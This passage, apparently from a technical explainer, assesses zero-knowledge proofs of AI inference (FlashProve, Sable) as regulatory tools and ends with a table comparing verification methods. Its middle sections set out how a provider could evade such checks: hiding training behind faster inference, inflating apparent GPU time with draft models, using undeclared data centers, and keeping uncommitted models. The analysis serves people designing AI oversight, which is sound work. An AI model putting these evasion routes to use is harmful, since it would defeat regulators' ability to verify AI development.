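A regulator that allows companies to serve only approved models could keep a list of commitments to those models and ask providers to prove that their outputs came from one of them. This is one of the better reasons to use a zkSNARK, because the regulator can check a closed model without holding its weights and therefore has no second copy to protect.

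The proofs show whether particular replies match an approved model, but they don't cover replies that the provider never submits. The regulator must therefore get its sample from customers or send its own requests.

The rule also has to define what counts as the same model. A provider with hundreds of fine-tuned versions, each with its own commitment, might need hundreds of approvals. An approved model given new instructions keeps the same commitment, even if those instructions make it do things the regulator never considered.

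### Why proofs of inference don't rule out training

Anthropic's most ambitious proposal is that the proofs could be part of a toolkit for checking compliance with pacing rules, which slow the development of more capable AI until safety work has caught up. According to 孙, some proposals would require companies to use certain hardware for inference and not for training stronger models. A regulator could then ask for proofs of the inference done in a given period. These proofs would show that the inference happened, but 孙 reports that they can't rule out that the company trained another model at the same time.

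A proof that one computation took place can't by itself show that the company did no training, because that claim covers everything that all of its chips did. To establish the claim, the regulator has to know how many chips there are and how much work they could have done, and then show that the proven inference used up nearly all of that capacity.

A company with 1,000 H100s can process about 690 billion tokens a day if each GPU processes about 8,000 tokens per second, roughly the speed of normal inference in FlashProve's benchmark. Convincing proof that the company processed that many tokens would show that it had no time left for training only if the GPUs couldn't run inference faster. The benchmark used about 13% of the chip's theoretical peak, so a company whose software reached 26% could do the same work with 500 GPUs and train on the rest.

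The company can also make its inference appear to have used more GPU time than it did. If a small model drafts the replies and the large model only checks them, the proofs still pass as long as the large model would have chosen every token. A regulator who assumes that the large model generated each token separately will then overestimate the GPU time.

A proof also doesn't identify the machine that ran the model, so the company could run its inference in a rented data center and use the declared chips for training. The company would also have to explain its use of GPUs to make the proofs. If it proved every reply, proving would take about 99% of its GPU time, so in practice it would prove only a sample. The regulator would then have to trust the log the sample came from, or compare that log with records from customers.

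Some inference is part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is ordinary inference, so proofs of it would pass. AI agents that do AI research also use inference. A rule meant to slow the development of better models may therefore fail to limit much of the relevant work if it allows unlimited inference.

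Laboratories are now discussing limits based partly on a different quantity, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory promise not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and discussed the measure's drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Inference proofs don't currently show a model's loss. In principle, a zkSNARK could prove a committed model's loss on a given text, since the loss depends on the same scores that FlashProve compares. But a company could still keep a better model for which it had never published a commitment.

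Rules based on training compute have a similar weakness. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that enforcement relies on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify training. They argue that zero-knowledge methods can provide one. A proof about a declared training run would be more relevant to these rules than a proof of inference, but a regulator would still have to look for undeclared runs. For that, it would need chip inventories, power measurements and inspections, and could use inference proofs as additional evidence.

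### Settings that don't fit yet

FlashProve is too slow to finish before each reply appears in a live chat, since even a request proved on its own takes more than a minute to prove and check. A service could show the reply immediately and add a mark once the proof arrives, which may be enough if nobody acts on the reply before then.

Long documents exceed the window, and extending it would make each proof take much more computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. Attention is about half of the computation in Sable's proofs of 16,384 tokens, according to Solberg. For an open model, Sable is the better choice for texts up to this length if the checker can handle proofs of several hundred megabytes.

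Agents with tools have most of the problems at once. An agent that repairs a program may read tens of thousands of tokens of code, call the model dozens of times and change files before the first proof is ready. Song designed FlashProve-Next to cover tool calls and conversations with many turns, but it doesn't cover text from other models, such as summaries of a long history, unless the provider commits to each of those models separately. For an agent that can do serious damage, controlling its permissions is more urgent than proving later which model it used.

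With sampled output, the whole-reply check can at most show that each token is plausible enough under the committed model. This may be sufficient to catch a much weaker substitute, but not for a lottery, a simulation or any other use where the provider could benefit from choosing the outcome. Sable checks the draw itself for open models, and hardware attestation can do so for closed ones.

### Choosing a method

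| Setting | Does FlashProve fit? | Binding limit | More practical option today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short decisions with a one-token answer | Yes, for a pilot | The provider has to serve the integer model | Attestation, if the client trusts the chip maker |
| Closed model behind a router | Rarely needed | The host has to make proofs | A signature from the model's maker |
| Open model behind a router | For short replies | 1,024 tokens | Rerunning a sample |
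| Comparing the tested and the served model | Partly | No proofs for long requests | Attestation, or an auditor with the weights |
| Tampered inference servers | Rarely | Rerunning takes far less GPU time | Rerunning a sample on separate machines |
| Source of a text | If the publisher cooperates | The prompt has to be public | Watermark and signed metadata |
| Search that found nothing | For small pieces of code | The provider can leave out attempts or cut replies short | An auditor who runs the search |
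| Only approved models in service | Partly | Replies that nobody submits | Inspections and the regulator's own test requests |
| Chips that do no training | Not by itself | Other computation leaves no trace in the proofs | Chip inventories, power measurements and inspections |
| Live chat that waits for the proof | No | More than a minute per reply | Attestation |
| Long documents | No | 1,024 tokens | Sable for open models, attestation for closed ones |
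| Agents with tools | No | 1,024 tokens, and actions before the proof | Attestation and limited permissions |
| Sampled output | Only as a loose check | The proof doesn't cover the draw | Sable for open models, attestation for closed ones |
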